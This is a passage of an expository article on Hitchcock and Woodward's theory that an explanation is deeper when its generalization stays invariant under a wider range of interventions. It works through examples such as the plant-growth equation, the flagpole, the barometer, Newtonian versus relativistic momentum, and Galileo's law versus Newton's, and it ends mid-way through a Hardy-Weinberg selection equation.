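# Hitchcock and Woodward's account of explanatory depth as range of invariance

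## Explanations, interventions and invariance

In the philosophy of science, explanatory depth is the respect in which one genuine explanation can be better than another. Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward proposed a way of measuring it in 2003. Explanations usually rest on a generalization, a formula or rule that links the thing to be explained to the factors that explain it. A generalization holds under some changes to the system and fails under others, and the set of changes under which it would continue to hold is its range of invariance. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, an explanation is deeper when its generalization has a wider range of invariance.

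Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, start from a contrast that they expect most people to recognize. Newton's explanation of the tides seems deep, while the explanation that the car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal seems shallow, even though it is true and names a cause. Philosophers have written a great deal about explanation but, as Hitchcock and Woodward complain, very little about why one explanation seems so much better than another. Their own answer presupposes an account of what makes something an explanation at all.

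Woodward had been working on that account for some years. He sketched it in a short conference paper, *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), and developed it at length in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) for fields such as biology and economics, where strict laws are scarce. Hitchcock came to the project as a commentator on a talk Woodward gave to the American Philosophical Association in 1997. The talk and the commentary grew into *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (Woodward and Hitchcock 2003), which defends the account of explanation. Part II, by Hitchcock and Woodward, adds the theory of depth.

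### Hempel's model

Woodward and Hitchcock observe that discussion of explanation in the second half of the twentieth century was dominated by the idea that every successful explanation must appeal to a law of nature. The best-known version of this idea is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means having to do with laws). In *Explanation*, Woodward describes it as the view that an explanation is a sound deductive argument with a law among its essential premises. For example, one can deduce how the planets move from the laws of motion, the law of gravitation and some facts about the planets' starting positions. Hempel thought that such an argument shows that one should have expected the outcome, and that to see this is to understand why it happened.

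The general premise has to be a law, not just a true generalization. It is a law that no sphere of uranium has a mass of 100,000 kilograms or more, because the critical mass of uranium is only a few kilograms. Presumably no sphere of gold is that heavy either, but that just happens to be true.

Even with this restriction, some arguments satisfy the model but explain nothing. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the best-known example: all men who take birth control pills regularly fail to get pregnant; Mr. Jones is a man who takes birth control pills regularly; therefore Mr. Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the generalization meets the usual criteria for a law. Anyone who knew the premises should have expected the outcome, even though the pills have nothing to do with it.

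Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example raises a different problem. When the sun is at an angle φ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan φ. Deducing s from h and φ explains the shadow's length. The same laws of optics permit the reverse deduction, h = s tan φ, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

One obvious diagnosis is that Hempel's model neglects causation. His followers would not have found this very helpful, because they thought causation itself needed an account, which they hoped to give in terms of laws. Woodward turns instead to experiment, and ties both causation and explanation to what would happen if something changed the cited factor.

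### The canonical form

Hitchcock and Woodward keep the deductive shape of Hempel's model and alter the demand on its general premise. An explanation, in their canonical form, looks like this:

> X1 = x1, ..., Xn = xn
>
> Y = g(X1, ..., Xn)
>
> Therefore Y = y = g(x1, ..., xn)

Y is the explanandum variable, the quantity whose value one wants to explain. X1 to Xn are the explanans variables, the quantities one cites to explain it. A variable can be any property that takes different values, such as mass, electric charge, or even whether something is a raven. The middle line is the explanatory generalization. Hitchcock and Woodward require that the values of the variables be true of the system, at least approximately, and that the generalization be invariant under what they call testing interventions. Most of their account concerns the second requirement.

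Their running example is the height Y of a plant that receives an amount X1 of water and an amount X2 of fertilizer:

> Y = a1X1 + a2X2 + U

U stands for unknown sources of error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each litre of water adds 2 centimetres (a1 = 2), each gram of fertilizer adds half a centimetre (a2 = 0.5), and U is 5. A plant that receives 10 litres and 20 grams then reaches 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 centimetres, and the derivation of this height has the canonical form.

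The equation may not explain the height, though. Someone could arrive at such an equation just by measuring many plants and fitting a line, and as Woodward stressed in 1997, an equation may fit the data well without describing what would happen to a plant that got more water. For example, the gardener might water the sunny bed more than the shady one, and the extra height there might be due entirely to the sun.

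### Interventions

To find out, one would have to change the water and leave alone everything else that matters to the plant's height. An intervention is an idealized version of such an experiment. It is a process I that changes X in such a way that Y changes, if it changes at all, only because X did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the four conditions that Woodward settled on by 2003, which come to this:

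- **M1.** I is the only cause of X. It sets the value of X and disconnects X from whatever determined it before.
- **M2.** I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- **M3.** Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M4.** I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, except for those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

Woodward uses a drug trial to motivate his conditions. Let X be whether a patient receives the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I the experimenter's assignment of patients to groups. If patients find out which group they are in, and hope by itself speeds recovery, then the assignment affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug, and M2 fails. If doctors give the drug to the healthier patients, then prior health influences both the assignment and recovery, and M3 fails. If the drug works by killing a bacterium,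 then the assignment also changes the number of bacteria, but M4 makes an exception for such cases because the bacteria lie on the path from the drug to recovery.

The correlation between barometer readings and storms breaks under intervention. Falling atmospheric pressure causes both storms and a drop in the reading, so the two occur together regularly enough that people use barometers to forecast the weather, but the reading has no effect on the storm. An experimenter who wants to know whether the reading causes the storm cannot simply wait for it to drop, since the pressure would then be changing it. Nor can the experimenter check the pressure first and set the dial to match, because the pressure would then cause the setting and, separately, the storm, which violates M3 however freely the experimenter chose. In Woodward's procedure, the experimenter moves the dial to a high or low reading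 according to the output of a random number generator that has no connection with the weather, nails the dial in place, and repeats the process. The reading then has nothing to do with the pressure, and its correlation with storms disappears.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it by intervention. If B is the barometer reading and S is the storm, P(S | B = b) is the probability of a storm given that one observes the reading b, and P(S | do(B = b)) is its probability given that an intervention has set the reading to b. A low reading is evidence of a storm unless someone has set it by intervention, so P(S | B = b) differs from P(S), while P(S | do(B = b)) equals P(S).

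Interventions need not involve human beings. The four conditions mention only causes, so a natural process with the right causal history counts as an intervention. Interventions also need not be feasible. Nobody can move the moon, but Newton's theory implies how the tides would change if something moved it, and what matters to Woodward is whether that implication is correct.

The definition raises an obvious worry about circularity, since every clause uses the notion of a cause, although its purpose is to clarify what causes and explanations are. Woodward grants that the definition cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but he denies that the circle is vicious. To establish that I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, one needs to know where I comes from, how it affects X, and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y. Drug trials seem to support him, since experimenters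 can randomize the assignment and keep patients ignorant of it without knowing whether the drug works.

### Testing interventions and what-if questions

A testing intervention is an intervention on X for which the generalization predicts a changed value of Y. In the canonical form, it sets the explanans variables to new values x1′, ..., xn′ such that g(x1′, ..., xn′) differs from y. Giving the plant two more litres of water and the same amount of fertilizer would be a testing intervention, since the equation predicts that its height would change from 35 to 39 centimetres. Giving it one more litre of water and 4 grams less fertilizer would not be, because the predicted gain of 2 centimetres and loss of 2 centimetres cancel out. If the plant did reach 35 centimetres after this second intervention, that would show very little, because it would also have done so if neither water nor fertilizer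 made any difference.

Woodward's 1997 list of three conditions did not include this requirement. His 2000 list of four included it as M2, which requires the generalization to predict a change in Y, so every intervention in that paper is a testing intervention. By 2003 he had removed the requirement from the definition and given it its own name. Whether a process changes X without disturbing anything else depends on the causes at work in the system. The later usage is more convenient because it keeps that question separate from whether the process tests a generalization, which depends on the generalization one has in mind.

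A generalization that holds under testing interventions lets us answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", which ask how Y would change if X changed. His example in the 1997 paper is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The field's strength is E = λ / (2πε0r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε0 is a constant. We can derive this formula from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges, by adding up the contributions of many short segments of wire. On Hempel's account, this derivation is enough for an explanation. But the formula also shows that the field would double if the charge density doubled, and halve at twice the distance. We can use the same method to work out the field of a wire bent into a circle, or of a charged sphere. We can also see that some changes would make no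 difference, such as replacing a copper wire with an iron one.

The argument about Mr. Jones fails at this point, because he would still not get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills. Woodward distinguishes two readings of the generalization about men and pills. If it concerns only men who take them, it is true but implies nothing about men who stop, so no intervention could test it. If it means that taking the pills makes the difference to whether a man becomes pregnant, it predicts pregnancies among men who stop, and is false. Ms. Jones, by contrast, is fertile, has intercourse regularly and takes the same pills. Without them she would, or at least might, have become pregnant, so the pills explain, if only crudely, why she did not.

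The same treatment solves the flagpole problem. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by fixing a board to the top of the pole doesn't change the pole's height.

### Changes to the variables and changes to the background

A generalization is invariant under a change if it would still hold after the change. The law of gravitation, F = Gm1m2/r², for example, gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. Some changes affect the variables in the law, such as one of the masses or the distance. Others affect the background conditions, which are everything that could change in or around the system but is not a variable in the generalization. These include the bodies' colour, their electric charge and, to use another of Woodward's examples, the Dow Jones average. The law holds under a wide range of both kinds of change.

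Woodward argues that whether a generalization explains anything at all depends only on its invariance under changes to its own variables, not under changes in background conditions. For example, the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes would, if true, have remained true had Mars been elsewhere in its orbit, had China had other leaders, or had the air pressure in Paris been higher. The statement is invariant under a vast number of changes in background conditions, but it explains nothing about any coin.

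The statement can be read as a claim about two variables, X (whether a coin is in Clinton's pocket) and Y (whether it is a dime). Dropping another dime into the pocket does not test the statement, because it predicts no change in a coin that is already a dime. The testing intervention is to drop in a penny. The statement then implies that the penny will turn into a dime, which it will not. The statement also fails under every other testing intervention on X.

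Requiring a generalization to hold under some background changes would exclude nothing, because any true generalization, however accidental, will hold under changes in things that have no causal connection with it. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, makes this argument against Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology who had proposed grading generalizations by how stable the conditions they depend on are across space and time. The correlation between two effects of a common cause, such as barometer readings and storms, holds under changes in unrelated things like the price of tea in China. It also holds when the barometer reading changes, as long as atmospheric pressure produces the change. The reading does not explain the storm, even though the correlation is stable under all these changes.

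### The minimum

Hitchcock and Woodward require that an explanatory generalization would continue to hold under at least one testing intervention on its variables, but not necessarily under all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) uses the example of Hooke's law, F = −kX, which relates a spring's restoring force to its extension. A spring breaks if it is stretched far enough, and the law no longer describes it. Short of that point, the extension can explain the force.

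An explanatory generalization therefore need not be a law or free of exceptions. The plant equation will fail if someone pours on enough water or, as Woodward remarks, heats the plant to 1000°C. It may also fail to fit other plants, even some that receive exactly the same water and fertilizer. It can still explain the height of this plant, provided that modest changes in water and fertilizer would alter the height by roughly the amounts it predicts. Mendel's law of segregation states that half of an organism's gametes carry one gene of each pair and half carry the other. Biologists use it to explain gene frequencies, although it has known exceptions.

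Woodward answers the worry that this is too permissive by pointing out that most physical laws also break down somewhere. Coulomb's law, for example, fails at distances so small that quantum effects become important. Anyone who disqualifies the plant equation because it holds only within limits must also disqualify most of what physicists use to explain things. This reply seems right, but there is still a large difference between the limits of Coulomb's law and those of the plant equation. Woodward regards that difference as one of degree.

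The minimum also rules out some explanations that cite laws. Nothing material can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it. On Hempel's model, citing this law can explain why a particle is moving slower than light. Woodward holds that it cannot, because the law gives no conditions under which the particle would have moved faster than light. This verdict is harder to accept than the one on Mr. Jones, whose pills are plainly irrelevant. However, Woodward offers his theory only as an account of causal explanation and leaves open whether there are other kinds.

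Explaining the car's speed by the pressure of Mary's foot on the pedal meets the minimum requirement for an explanation, because the car would have gone faster if she had pressed a little harder. Newton's explanation of the tides meets it too. The difference in depth between them must therefore lie above that minimum, where Hitchcock and Woodward treat depth as a matter of degree.

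## A wider range of changes to the explanatory variables

Newton's theory of the tides and the rule about Mary's gas pedal both answer some what-if questions correctly, but Newton's theory answers more. Hitchcock and Woodward treat answering a wider range of what-if questions as equivalent to being invariant under a wider range of interventions, so on their account Newton's theory gives the deeper explanation.

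All of these questions concern the system whose behaviour one wants to explain. Suppose someone asks why a stone took three seconds to fall. One could answer by citing Galileo's law of falling bodies joined to a law about gases. The combined law has wider scope because it also applies to gases. But Hitchcock and Woodward point out that it explains the stone's fall no more deeply than Galileo's law alone, since the part about gases adds nothing about how the time of the fall would change.

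The plant equation is only slightly above the minimum. A theory of the physiology of plant growth would presumably still hold where the plant's response to water is no longer linear, so it would provide deeper explanations. The account has no unit for measuring depth. Marcellesi (2016) notes in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy* that the account only supports judgments that one generalization is deeper than another with respect to a particular outcome.

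Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another that explains the same outcome. The first five concern changes to an explanans variable X that appears in both generalizations, and the last two concern background conditions and variables that one of the generalizations leaves out. In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) argues that each of the seven allows a generalization to answer more what-if questions, though this is easier to see for some than for others.

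### Accuracy within the same range

Two generalizations may hold over the same range of values of X while one gives more accurate values for Y. Hitchcock and Woodward count the more accurate one as more invariant. Their example is Galileo's law in the form h = 4.9t², where h is the height of the drop in metres and t is the time it takes in seconds. The number 4.9 is half the acceleration due to gravity, which varies slightly from place to place, and 4.916 is more accurate near the poles. For a drop of 100 metres there, ignoring air resistance, the rounded law gives 4.518 seconds and the corrected law gives 4.510.

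It seems odd to call this an increase in invariance, since both laws can be used to answer the same questions, one just more accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward partly concede this, saying that it might be natural to regard accuracy as a virtue distinct from depth. Weslake also observes that we do not necessarily consider a more accurate generalization deeper.

However, whether a more accurate law also has a wider range can depend on how much error one tolerates. In his 2003 book, as quoted in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Woodward counts a generalization as invariant if it holds "up to some appropriate level of approximation". Near the poles, the rounded law overstates the time of every fall by about 0.16 per cent. If one tolerates errors of 1 per cent, the two laws have the same range. If one tolerates only 0.1 per cent, the rounded law doesn't hold there for any height, and the corrected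 law has the wider range in the ordinary sense. Hitchcock and Woodward give no rule for choosing the tolerance, which presumably depends on what one wants the explanation for.

Accuracy can also conflict with depth. A line fitted to measurements of many plants may give their heights more accurately than a physiological theory, because the theory must simplify. Hitchcock and Woodward see the same conflict in economics. Old-fashioned institutional economics often describes particular firms and markets accurately but explains little about them, while modern industrial organization theory explains more but neglects many of the details. If accuracy were a kind of depth, each theory would be deeper than the other in one respect. Hitchcock and Woodward accept this consequence because they do not think depth has a single dimension.

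### A strictly larger range

The most straightforward comparison is between a generalization that holds over a range R and another that holds over all of R and some further values as well. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate it with Newtonian mechanics and special relativity. In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m and speed v has momentum p = mv. In special relativity its momentum is

> p = γmv, where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

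and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, γ is about 1.005, so Newton's formula is wrong by only half a per cent. At nine tenths of the speed of light, γ is about 2.29, and the true momentum is more than twice what Newton's formula gives.

Momentum determines how long a constant force takes to bring a body to rest. Suppose we have explained how long it took to stop a particle travelling at 0.1c, and someone asks how long it would have taken if the particle had been travelling at 0.9c. Newton's formula gives nine times as long. The relativistic formula gives the correct answer, which is about twenty and a half times as long. It also gives correct answers to many other questions that Newton's formula gets wrong, so it provides the deeper explanation even of how long it took to stop the slow particle.

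It is also slightly more accurate at low speeds, and Hitchcock and Woodward note that the two kinds of improvement often come together. Where the range of Newton's formula ends depends on how much error one tolerates:

| Largest tolerated error | Newton's formula holds up to about |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.045c |
| 1 per cent | 0.14c |
| 10 per cent | 0.44c |

If one tolerated no error, Newton's formula would hold only for bodies at rest and nobody could use it to explain anything, so even the minimum requirement needs some tolerance. But the ranking does not depend on the tolerance chosen, because the relativistic formula holds at every speed below c. Other generalizations have sharper limits. Woodward points out that the relation between the gas pedal and the car's speed fails if someone presses hard enough to destroy the pedal mechanism. The choice of tolerance makes little difference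 to where that relation's range ends.

The wider of two ranges cannot simply be the one with more interventions, because there are infinitely many speeds both between 0 and 0.14c and between 0 and c. Marcellesi (2012) argues in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* that the problem arises even when a variable has only a few values. The gear stick in his car has a few positions, but infinitely many slightly different hand movements would put it into third gear. If each movement counts as an intervention, every explanatory generalization is invariant under infinitely many interventions.

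The relativistic formula holds at every speed at which Newton's formula holds, and also at speeds where Newton's fails, so its range is wider. We can establish this without counting the speeds in either range, but we can't tell how much wider the range is. Nor can we use this method to rank two ranges when each includes values that the other lacks.

### Ranges that only partly overlap

Suppose a plant received 10 litres of water, and two equations relate its height to the amount of water. Equation A holds from 1 litre to 10.5 litres, and equation B holds from 7 litres to 14. Both hold at 10 litres and at amounts slightly above and below it, so both can explain the plant's height.

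Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that we might prefer one equation to the other because it is more accurate where their ranges overlap, here between 7 and 10.5 litres, or because the actual value lies further inside its range. We can learn a lot from equation A about what would have happened with less water, but almost nothing about what would have happened with more. Equation B covers substantial changes in both directions, so it may be reasonable to prefer B on the second ground.

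For a plant that received 7.5 litres, the same consideration favours A. For a plant that received 5 litres, only A can explain the height. The ranking of two equations can thus change from one plant to another even though the equations and their ranges stay the same. This is less strange than it sounds, because an explanation of a plant's height is supposed to tell us what would have happened to that plant. If the ranges do not overlap, the actual value lies in at most one of them, so there is at most one explanation and no depth to compare.

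The two grounds can conflict. A might be more accurate between 7 and 10.5 litres while B has the more central range. It is also unclear why a central position should matter so much, given that A covers a span of 9.5 litres and B only 7. Hitchcock and Woodward say only that such preferences "may be reasonable". They could be defended on the ground that we most want to know about small changes in either direction, but Hitchcock and Woodward do not argue for this. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, discuss a similar problem about background conditions. They think that comparing partly overlapping or disjoint sets may be impossible unless one can measure how many conditions each set contains and how important they are. The same seems true of interventions on X.

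### Ranges with gaps

A generalization can also hold at scattered values of X and fail everywhere in between. To show what is wrong with this, Hitchcock and Woodward construct what they call a "Goodmanized" version of Galileo's law, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented artificial predicates that fit all the observations made so far and go wrong afterwards. In its simplest form, their doctored law is

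> h + (h − h0)(h − h1) = 4.9t²

Let h0 be 4.9 metres and h1 be 19.6 metres, and treat the heights as plain numbers. At either of these heights one of the brackets is zero, the product disappears, and Galileo's law is left. At any other height the product is not zero, and the doctored law gives the wrong time:

| Height in metres | Left side of the doctored law | Time by the doctored law | Time by Galileo's law |
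|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 6.28 | 1.13 s | 0.99 s |
| 4.9 | 4.9 | 1 s | 1 s |
| 5 | 3.54 | 0.85 s | 1.01 s |
| 10 | −38.96 | none | 1.43 s |
| 19.6 | 19.6 | 2 s | 2 s |
| 30 | 291.04 | 7.71 s | 2.47 s |

At 10 metres the left side is 10 + (5.1 × −9.6), or about −39. No real number has a negative square, so according to the doctored law the object never lands. The same is true of every height between about 5.3 and 18.2 metres.

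Suppose someone dropped a stone from 4.9 metres and wants to explain why it took one second to fall. Raising the height to 19.6 metres is a testing intervention, because the doctored law predicts that the time would change from one second to two. This prediction is correct, so the doctored law holds under at least one testing intervention, which was supposed to be enough for an explanation. One could multiply in more brackets to make the law correct at a hundred heights without making it a better explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward compare the doctored law to a broken watch that shows the right time twice a day, and conclude that the law explains nothing.

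They therefore propose that an explanatory generalization should hold under all testing interventions that set its variables to values within some neighbourhood of the actual ones. For a single variable X with actual value x0, this means that for some distance d, possibly very small, the generalization would hold if an intervention set X to any value between x0 − d and x0 + d. Galileo's law meets this condition at 4.9 metres, but the doctored law does not, because however small d is, the product of the brackets is not zero at some heights within d of 4.9 metres.

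Hitchcock and Woodward point out that the requirement resembles one in a theory of causation that the philosopher David Lewis published in 2000. In Lewis's theory, one event influences another only if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the first would have altered the second. Both proposals give special weight to small departures from what actually happened.

The requirement is hard to combine with a tolerance for error, however. If one tolerates errors of 1 per cent in the time, the doctored law holds throughout a small neighbourhood, because it is accurate enough for every height within 6 millimetres of 4.9 metres. Any smooth curve through the right point is approximately right close to it. The remedy is to ask whether the generalization gets the *change* in Y approximately right, which is how Hitchcock and Woodward state the condition for the plant equation. Raising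 the stone by one centimetre would lengthen its fall by about a thousandth of a second, but the doctored law implies that it would shorten the fall by about fourteen thousandths. The doctored law fails this test however close to 4.9 metres one looks, while the plant equation can still pass it.

Gaps further from the actual values are less serious. Weslake distinguishes between how continuous a generalization's range is overall and whether it is continuous around the actual value. If a law held from 0 to 10 metres and from 12 to 50, it could certainly explain why a stone dropped from 4.9 metres took one second to fall, and a law that also held between 10 and 12 metres would be deeper. But this is another case of one range containing another. It is harder to say whether an unbroken range from 0 to 15 metres would be better than the longer range with the gap. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory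 depth* (2019), a paper on physical models, lists the topology of a range among the things one might compare, but we can know that a range has a gap without knowing how much the gap should count.

The neighbourhood requirement is also hard to apply to variables with only a few values. Blanchard and colleagues describe Mary's car with two such variables, one for whether she presses the pedal and one for whether the car accelerates. If a neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, it can consist of the actual value alone, and then it contains no testing intervention. It is more sensible to read the requirement as including the nearest other value. For the pedal, the only other value is not pressing it, so the requirement reduces to the original minimum. Since the pedal variable can change in only one way, no generalization about it alone can be deeper than another by having a wider range.

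With several two-valued variables there is more room. Suppose that a lamp on a staircase has two switches, both down, and that flipping either of them turns it on, but flipping both leaves it off. Compare two generalizations:

- The lamp is on if at least one switch is up.
- The lamp is on if exactly one switch is up.

Both generalizations correctly predict the result of flipping a single switch. If the neighbourhood of the actual state consists of the states that one flip can reach, both meet the requirement. Only the second correctly predicts the result of flipping both switches, so it has the wider range and is deeper. The requirement works well here because one flip is, in a natural sense, a smaller change than two.

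Some variables have no such ordering. Suppose the variable is which of four brands of fertilizer a plant received. No brand is nearer to the actual one than any other, so it makes no sense to ask whether a generalization skips over values in between. One could require the generalization to hold for all four brands, or for at least one brand besides the actual one, which is the old minimum. Hitchcock and Woodward do not discuss such cases. A generalization that is right about two brands and wrong about the other two does not seem worthless in the way the doctored law does. This is some reason to prefer the weaker requirement and treat the errors as a lack of depth.

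### How a variable is set

Whether a generalization holds sometimes depends on how X came to have its value, as well as on the value itself. Hitchcock and Woodward give two examples about watering a plant. In the first, the water comes from a high-pressure hose that damages the plant. The plant equation then gives the wrong height, but using the hose does not count as an intervention on the amount of water, because the hose also affects the height in a way that does not depend on that amount. In the second, someone pours a lot of water on the plant on the last day of the growing season. This may well count as an intervention, since only water reaches the plant, yet the plant will not become dramatically taller.

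Hitchcock and Woodward admit that the boundary between the two kinds of case is fuzzy, but they think little depends on it. Either way, the equation holds only if one supplies the water by certain methods. A generalization less sensitive to the method would hold under more interventions and so be deeper.

In the case of the last-day watering, the fault lies in the variable. The total amount of water is a genuine cause of the plant's height, but it is too coarse, because it does not distinguish between water in the first week and water in the last. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest replacing it with a series of variables, one for each week. Take the plant from the earlier example, which received 10 litres of water and 20 grams of fertilizer and grew to 35 centimetres. Suppose that its season lasted four weeks, and that W1 to W4 are the litres it received in each. With invented coefficients, the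 new equation might be

> Y = 3W1 + 3W2 + 2W3 + 0W4 + 0.5X2 + 5

If the gardener supplies 2.5 litres every week, the water contributes 7.5 + 7.5 + 5 + 0 = 20 centimetres, and the height is again 35 centimetres. The old equation gives the same result because its coefficient of 2 is the average of the four weekly coefficients. But if all 10 litres arrive in the last week, the new equation gives 15 centimetres, while the old one still gives 35. With two more litres, the old equation gives a height of 39 centimetres whenever they arrive. The new equation gives 41 centimetres if the extra water arrives in the first week and 35 if it arrives in the last.

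The total would be a good enough variable if a litre had the same effect in every week. Otherwise the old equation is reliable only as long as gardeners keep to the watering pattern that its coefficient reflects. The new equation adds up separate contributions from each week, so it cannot represent the harm a long dry spell does to a plant, which depends on several weeks together. It would also still fail if someone used the high-pressure hose. Ideally, Hitchcock and Woodward write, a generalization would not be sensitive to how its variables came to have their values, but each revision may leave it sensitive to some other way of setting them.

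Agronomists have run into the same problem with real crops. Smith and Steduto, in *Yield response to water*, describe an equation that the FAO, the food and agriculture agency of the United Nations, published in the late 1970s:

> 1 − Ya/Yx = Ky (1 − ETa/ETx)

Ya is the actual yield and Yx the maximum yield. ETa and ETx are the actual and maximum evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates from the soil or passes through the plants. Ky measures how strongly a water shortage affects the yield. For maize over a whole season it is 1.25, so a shortfall of 20 per cent in evapotranspiration reduces the yield by 25 per cent. But Ky depends heavily on when the shortage occurs. It is 0.4 while the plants are growing leaves and stems, 1.5 during flowering, 0.5 while the grain is forming and 0.2 during ripening. A 20 per cent shortfall during flowering therefore reduces the yield by 30 per cent, and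 one during ripening reduces it by 4 per cent.

Hitchcock and Woodward recommend repairing the plant equation by splitting the season into stages. This does not remove all the variation, since Smith and Steduto report that Ky may vary as much within a crop as between crops. The FAO attributes the variability of Ky to the equation's combining of quantities such as evaporation from the soil, which does not benefit the crop, and the water that passes through the plants. The FAO's later model, AquaCrop, separates these two and calculates crop growth only from the water that passes through the plants.

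A variable can also be too coarse because it combines causes that work in opposite directions. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who study total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. An intervention can set total cholesterol to "medium" with high LDL and low HDL, which makes the probability of heart disease 0.8, or with low LDL and high HDL, which makes it 0.1. A randomized trial of a single drug would produce just one result and would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have produced a very different one.

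In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that the risk is 0.3 whichever component is high. Total cholesterol is then a good variable for explaining heart disease, even though one can still set it in different ways. A generalization about LDL and HDL separately would imply the same relation between the total and the risk, so a finer description does not always make an explanation deeper in this respect.

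It is not always clear whether to describe such a failure as sensitivity to how X is set or to background conditions. Blanchard and colleagues treat the kind of cholesterol as a background condition of the claim that high cholesterol causes heart disease, because neither variable in that claim represents it. By the same reasoning, the week in which the water arrives is a background condition of the original plant equation. Under either description, the repair is to add the missing information to the generalization as a variable.

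## Background conditions and the variables left out

A generalization that leaves out a variable is liable to fail when that variable changes. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo pointed out that tests on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between the pressure on a car's gas pedal and its top speed, but that this relation might stop holding as soon as any working part of the car changed. Woodward adds that hills, headwinds and a different fuel mixture would also disrupt it. The sixth way on Hitchcock and Woodward's list is that one generalization may be deeper than another because it is less sensitive to background conditions like these.

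Hitchcock and Woodward see a tension in their own suggestion that an explanation is deeper when its generalization survives more background changes. The example of the coins in Clinton's pocket showed that surviving such changes cannot make a generalization explanatory. The two authors don't consider this an outright contradiction, since something might improve an explanation without being enough for one. Still, it would be odd if depth came from a property that the statement about the coins has in abundance.

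Hitchcock and Woodward hold that a generalization is sensitive to a background condition because it leaves out a variable on which Y depends, and that a less sensitive generalization includes that variable. How long a stone takes to fall doesn't depend on the price of tea in China, so every law of falling bodies still holds when the price changes, and this gives none of them an advantage over the others. A car's speed does depend on the slope of the road, so a formula for speed has to include the slope to hold on hills as well as on flat ground.

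Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that all interesting cases of the sixth way are really cases of the seventh, where one generalization makes explicit a dependence that the other leaves in the background. They consider this "perhaps, the most fundamental way" for one explanation to be deeper than another, because the point of explaining something is to show what it depends on.

### Galileo's law and Newton's

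Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², has two variables, the height and the time. The mass and radius of the Earth also matter, but the law hides them in the number 4.9. Newton's second law and his law of gravitation bring them into the open. At the surface of a body of mass M and radius R, a stone falls with acceleration g = GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant, so for a short fall

> h = ½ (GM/R²) t²

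For the Earth, g comes to about 9.8 metres per second squared, and half of that is Galileo's 4.9. Mars has about a tenth of the Earth's mass and half its radius, which makes g about 3.7. The two formulas give these times for a fall of 100 metres, ignoring air resistance:

| Situation | Galileo's law | Newton's formula |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth as it is | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |
| The Earth with twice its mass | 4.5 s | 3.2 s |
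| The Earth with twice its radius and the same mass | 4.5 s | 9.0 s |
| Mars | 4.5 s | 7.3 s |

We can use either formula to explain why the stone took four and a half seconds to fall on the Earth, and to work out how long it would have taken from a different height. Only Newton's formula gives the right time if the planet changes. The Earth's mass is a variable in Newton's formula, so increasing it is an intervention on that variable, whereas for Galileo's law it is a change in background conditions. All the questions in the table concern the same stone, so the advantage of Newton's formula here does not come from covering more objects.

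Galileo's law also fails for falls from very great heights, where gravity is weaker. For a stone dropped from one Earth radius above the ground, it gives a fall time of 19 minutes, while Newton's law of gravitation gives about 34 and a half. Newton's law improves on Galileo's in a different way here, by holding over a larger range of a variable that both laws contain. The short formula above lacks this improvement because it treats g as constant during the fall.

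One might try to rescue Galileo's law by adding a condition: if a stone falls near the surface of a body with the Earth's mass and radius, then h = 4.9t². A stone on Mars is no exception to this restricted law because the law does not apply there, but for the same reason we cannot use it to work out how long the stone would take to fall. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that the law is not invariant under testing interventions on the mass and radius, since it makes no prediction about what would happen if they changed. The generalization about men and birth control pills had the same defect when it concerned only men who take them. A deeper law has to give the time of fall for other masses and radii as well.

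### The Hardy-Weinberg law

Hitchcock and Woodward's second example comes from population genetics. Suppose that a gene has two forms, or alleles, A and a, which make up fractions p and q of all the copies in a population. Every individual carries two copies. According to the Hardy-Weinberg law, one generation of random mating produces the three possible genotypes, AA, Aa and aa, in the proportions

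> p², 2pq and q²

Under the Hardy-Weinberg law, if alleles A and a are equally common, a quarter of newborns are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa. We can also use the law to answer some what-if questions. For example, if only a tenth of the copies were a, 1 per cent of newborns would be aa. But the law holds only if there is no migration, mutation or selection, mating is random, and each allele has an equal chance of entering a gamete. These are background conditions, which population geneticists turn into variables in more complex equations.

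Woodward discusses the equation for selection against aa. Suppose that AA and Aa individuals reproduce equally well, and that aa individuals contribute less to the next generation by a fraction s. In one generation, the frequency of a then changes by

> Δq = −spq² / (1 − sq²)

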